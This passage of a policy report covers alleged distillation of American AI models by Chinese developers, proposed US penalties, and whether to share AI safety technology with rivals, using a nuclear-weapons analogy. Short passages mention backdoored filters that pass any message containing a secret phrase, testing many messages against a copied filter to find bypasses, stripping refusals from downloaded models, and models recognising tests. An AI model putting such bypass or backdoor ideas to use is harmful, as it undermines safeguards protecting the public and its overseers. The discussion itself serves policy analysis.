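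| Company | Blamed on safeguards against distillation | Blamed on the chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Part of the reason GLM-5.5 missed its November release | Could push GLM-5.5 from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Slower work and a switch to Google's and Meta's models | Could push Kimi K4 to about mid-2027 if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing |

The middle column lists delays that have already happened, and the last column lists forecasts. Moonshot is more exposed to the chip rule because it trains its models on rented computers abroad. It has been looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Constantin reports that Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips.

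This account rests entirely on a few anonymous sources, and a person close to a delayed project might rather blame American safeguards than the project's own engineers. If the sources are right, distillation contributed enough to these models that losing it matters, which contradicts Moonshot's statement crediting Kimi K3 to its own innovations.

The safeguards have not stopped Z.ai from improving its models. On 23 November, it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. Making distillation harder may thus push Chinese developers towards innovations that American companies cannot withhold.

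Chinese models trail American ones in hacking by only about four months, so a further delay of a few months gives software companies useful extra time to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that exploits them. The delay could also tempt a developer that has fallen behind to skip precautions, such as the two weeks of testing that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3, though there is no sign yet that either company has done so.

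The delayed models will also be a rough test of Anthropic's view that distillation causes weak safeguards. If GLM-5.5 was trained on much less American data than GLM-5.3 but is just as easy to misuse, distillation was probably not the main cause.

### Bills, sanctions and Chinese countermeasures

Distilling a model in violation of the seller's terms of service is a breach of contract, but an American company would struggle to enforce the contract against a shell company using a false identity. Some members of Congress therefore want new penalties. One bill, H.R. 8283, was introduced in the House in April 2026. Hartman and colleagues call it the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 and describe it as one of several proposals aimed at people who extract the abilities of closed models. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it and the president signs it before the current Congress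 ends in early January 2027.

The White House has mostly relied on warnings. A commentary in Lawfare called the White House's April plan "governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would scare Chinese developers. The September advisory recommends three actions, all for American companies, and none of them penalises a distiller. The United States has restricted exports to Z.ai since January 2025, before anyone publicly accused Z.ai of distilling American models.

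Supporters of penalties argue that technical defences leave the distiller free to try again. A banned account costs little to replace, but losing foreign customers or suppliers would hurt a company such as Alibaba, which does a lot of business abroad. Penalties would also apply whichever American model the distiller turned to next. Supporters also see distillation as a way around the chip controls.

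Penalties also require better evidence than a warning does, and the advisory's muddled list of DeepSeek's teacher models would not be enough to justify them. A government that punished the wrong company would struggle to persuade other countries to join in. A broadly worded law could also apply to researchers who send a model thousands of unusual requests to test its safety.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry went further on 9 September, saying China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Chen and Li. They do not report what those measures would be.

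China could retaliate by limiting foreign access to its open-weight models. Nearly 200 American startups have already urged the US government not to cut off that access, because they depend on the models to compete. A Chinese restriction would help safety by reducing the number of people who could download Z.ai's next GLM model and remove its refusals, but it would also prevent foreign institutes from testing the model without the company's permission.

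## Sharing safety technology with rivals

The measures against distillation all withhold something from Chinese developers. If copiers tend to leave safeguards behind, American companies or officials could share those safeguards instead. The United States faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. An accidental explosion or a stolen warhead in a rival country could have endangered Americans too, but helping to prevent either might also have strengthened the rival.

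In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four US decisions about whether to share safety technology. The United States shared it in two cases and withheld it in the other two.

### Four decisions about nuclear safety

The best-known nuclear safety device is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The earliest versions, from around 1960, were little more than electrically driven combination locks. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe. American officials let the Soviet Union know about the idea. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech that December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

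Later safety devices are part of the weapon itself. In modern American designs, a switch called a strong link keeps electricity away from the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of signals. Engineers design another part, the weak link, to fail early in a fire, so that the weapon stops working before the strong link can fail. Designing these links requires knowing how all the nearby parts behave in a fire or a crash, so it is hard to teach someone how to do it without discussing the inside of a warhead.

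| Recipient | Period | Technology | US decision | Contact between weapons scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic locks | Shared | Little |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex devices | Withheld | Some from 1994, cut off in 1999 |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Withheld | Very little |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex devices | Shared | Extensive |

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that its warheads and nuclear material would go missing. Engineers from American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on storing and tracking the material. They agreed beforehand on what they could discuss, and they mostly shared methods rather than weapon designs.

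China might have welcomed similar help. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, remembers China as a latecomer to nuclear science, power and safety that was "eager to learn" (Hecker, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, 2026). Chinese weapons scientists began exchanges with American laboratories in 1994, but the United States did not share its advanced safety devices. The exchanges ended in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

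Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration considered giving Pakistan modern locks for its weapons but decided against it. David Sanger and William Broad of The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had instead spent almost $100 million on other help, such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment. They also reported that Pakistani officials feared American locks would contain hidden switches that could disable the weapons.

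### Why simple devices are easier to share

Ding argues that a simple safety device can spread as an idea. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded lock on a warhead was practical, they could design their own without seeing an American one or showing anyone a Soviet warhead. The Soviet Union later developed locks, though it is unclear how much the American disclosures contributed.

Complex devices also depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experienced engineers seldom write down. Soviet programmers ran into a similar problem when they copied IBM's operating systems without learning why IBM had built them that way. People pass on tacit knowledge by working together, which here means working on some of the most secret objects either country owns. Ding therefore expects a government to share complex safety technology only when the two sides' scientists already trust each other.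 American scientists had built that trust with Russian scientists but had much less chance to do so with Chinese and Pakistani scientists.

Domestic politics also explains part of the pattern, because a speech about a simple lock attracts far less criticism than sending engineers to a rival's weapons laboratory. Helping China soon after the Tiananmen Square killings, or Pakistan soon after its nuclear tests, would have been hard to defend in Congress. But the United States shared the locks with the Soviet Union in 1962, when relations were at least as bad, and refused them to Pakistan after 2001, when Pakistan had become a partner against al-Qaeda.

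Proliferation risk, the danger of helping nuclear weapons spread, is a better explanation for Pakistan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States from helping any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is not one of the five. Better locks might also have made Pakistan's leaders more willing to keep assembled weapons ready for use. The explanation is weaker for China, which is one of the five. In Russia, the risk of theft was a reason to share safety technology.

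Russia also had less to gain militarily than China did, because its warheads were already about as advanced as America's. That could explain the different treatment even if trust played no part. Four cases with a single donor are too few to settle this, but Ding's argument does explain why Washington told its most dangerous enemy about one safety device and later withheld other devices from weaker countries.

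### Which AI safeguards are easy to share

Ding's evidence comes from nuclear weapons, so applying it to AI is an inference. The test here is whether a developer could adopt a safeguard from published material alone, without either side seeing the other's systems.

| Safeguard | What the recipient needs | Ease of sharing | What sharing could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tools | Code and instructions | Easy | Little, unless the test questions are secret |
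| Refusal data | Example requests and replies | Easy | Which requests the donor considers dangerous |
| Open filters | A small model or a set of written rules | Easy | Ways around the same filter elsewhere |
| Filtering of pretraining text | A method, and experts to decide what to remove | Moderate | Which facts matter most for a weapon |
| Usage monitoring | Software, customer records and trained staff | Hard | How the operator spots misuse |
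| Incident response | People who know the system and can act quickly | Hard | What the model can do, and which flaws remain |

Much of the safety technology that is easy to share is already public. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests on models. In October 2025, Anthropic published Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to look for bad behaviour in other models, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight filter that checks messages against a written policy. Alibaba had published its own filters, Qwen3Guard, in September. It evidently could build them without American engineers, as the Soviet Union could build its own locks for nuclear weapons.

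Refusal data is almost as easy to share. The set that China Unicom's researchers used to improve DeepSeek's distilled models would fit on any laptop. Developers also need some know-how, such as leaving out borderline replies, but a short paper can explain this to developers anywhere.

Monitoring is much harder to share. To tell a security researcher from a criminal, an operator has to know what its ordinary customers do, which warnings usually turn out to be false, and when to close an account. Sharing the software would not provide that experience. AI companies also have an unusually direct reason to keep their monitoring methods secret, because they use the same methods to catch distillers. If Anthropic taught Alibaba how it links thousands of accounts to one customer, Alibaba would learn how to avoid the next ban.

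Chinese developers may already have the safeguards that are easiest to share. DeepSeek already knows how to write a filter, and any developer that can train a frontier model can train it to refuse. The evidence suggests that the safety gap comes more from low investment than from missing technology, and free refusal data would not change a company's priorities.

A nuclear lock served the recipient's own interests, since Soviet leaders did not want a rogue officer to fire a missile. The closest parallel in AI is protection against agent hijacking, which Chinese developers have a commercial reason to adopt. They have less reason to adopt model refusals that mainly protect third parties, unless their government or customers demand them.

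### The fear of hidden access

Pakistan's worry about hidden switches applies to some AI safeguards too. A developer can read a test program line by line, but nobody can read a filter's weights that way. An American filter could let through any message containing a secret phrase, and ordinary tests would probably miss this backdoor. American officials would have the same reason to distrust a Chinese filter.

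Refusal data is easier to inspect, and the risk of subliminal learning seems small between different companies' models. A Chinese developer might still hesitate because US security agencies have advised secretly altering answers. Sabotage and safety assistance are hard to combine, since each warning to check American data for tampering makes safety data offered in good faith less welcome.

A suspicious recipient is safest taking the idea and building its own safeguard. This works for filters and tests, but works badly for incident response, where the two sides would have to tell each other what went wrong. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials favour safety talks partly because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument helps to win support for the talks in Washington, but it also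 gives Beijing a reason to say little in them.

### Talks between the United States and China

The Biden administration and the Chinese government held a round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The clearest exchange in 2025 was between researchers, when people from American AI companies and Chinese universities contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that includes safety work competitors could cooperate on.

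Official talks resumed at President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Rivals can agree most easily on this kind of danger, because neither government wants a criminal gang or a terrorist group to have such a model.

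On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng a system for reporting AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to the Associated Press story *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). The talks left out chip controls, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

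By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the U.S. and Chinese governments had agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the next round would be in November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

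On 10 November, Bessent gave the most specific account of what the two sides might share. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to a Reuters story carried by ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

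Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. China's public account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

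The new American rule on rented computing power took effect on the day of that meeting. The safety talks and the chip controls have therefore continued at the same time, though there appears to be no public report of a separate November round between officials. Neither government has announced giving the other a test, a filter or any safety data. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

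The governments' agreements so far mostly fall at the easy end of Ding's scale. An incident channel requires a contact on each side and a shared definition of an incident, but no tacit knowledge. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might cause a nuclear explosion. Responding to an AI incident together would be harder, because engineers might need to see the other side's logs or model.

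*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management despite the accusations of AI theft. Deeper cooperation would need trust, which is scarce, and earlier contacts have not lasted. The US and China opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing in 2016, but their rivalry has since halted official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Even so, experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

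OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to advance safety research and best practices. According to Fudan University's analysis, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now also use it to share information about Chinese distillers. A Chinese company could hardly join the forum's safety discussions under these conditions.

### What the law allows

The American Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, generally do not cover information and software that anyone can obtain. An American company can therefore publish a test or a set of refusals for anyone, including Z.ai, without a licence. It would probably need a licence to send Z.ai unpublished safety software, because Z.ai is on the Entity List.

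Sharing much unpublished safety know-how with Chinese companies that are not on the list probably needs no licence either, especially now that BIS has rescinded its control on model weights. Help for military or intelligence users is much more restricted. Some hacking tools also need a licence, but the rules make exceptions for disclosing software flaws and responding to cyber incidents, which are two of the most likely subjects for cooperation.

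Chinese law could be the greater obstacle to sharing details of software flaws that AI models find. Since 2021, China has required companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. It also forbids people to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory whose model found a flaw in Microsoft's software could tell Microsoft, but not an American government institute tracking what such models can do.

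Congress may make it harder to share safety technology with rivals. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several export control bills, including H.R. 8283, the bill against distillation. The Fudan analysts say the bills would together tighten controls on the spread of model and algorithmic capabilities. Controls worded that broadly could also cover safety methods unless Congress exempted them.

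### Objections to sharing

Safety methods can make a model more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Sharing tests of hacking ability carries a more immediate risk. A good test includes a realistic task and a program that checks whether the model succeeded, and a developer needs both for reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3's gains in hacking came from training of this kind. If an American institute gave China its private hacking tests, they could be used as training material.

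The risk is much lower for refusal data, which teaches a model to decline. An institute could also share its test methods and results while keeping the tasks private, though the recipient would have to take more on trust.

Sharing a defence can also help attackers get past it. Anyone with a copy of a filter can privately test millions of messages against it and keep the ones that get through. Cryptographers publish their encryption methods because security depends on a secret key, which each user can change. An AI filter has no such key, so publishing it gives an attacker more help. Public tests also become less useful as models like Kimi K3 learn to recognise them. A developer can reduce both problems by publishing older or weaker versions and keeping its best filter and newest tests private.

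Opponents of distillation also object that safety assistance would excuse copying. A company that took Claude's abilities without permission would receive the safeguards free, while Anthropic had paid to develop both. Other governments might also take official help as a sign that Washington had accepted the copying. The United States had a similar reason not to reward Pakistan for its nuclear tests.

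This complaint applies more to a special programme for accused companies than to publishing safeguards for everyone. Withholding safeguards also seems a poor way to deter copying. Chinese developers have released models without strong protection against misuse, and hundreds of millions of downloads suggest that few users mind its absence.
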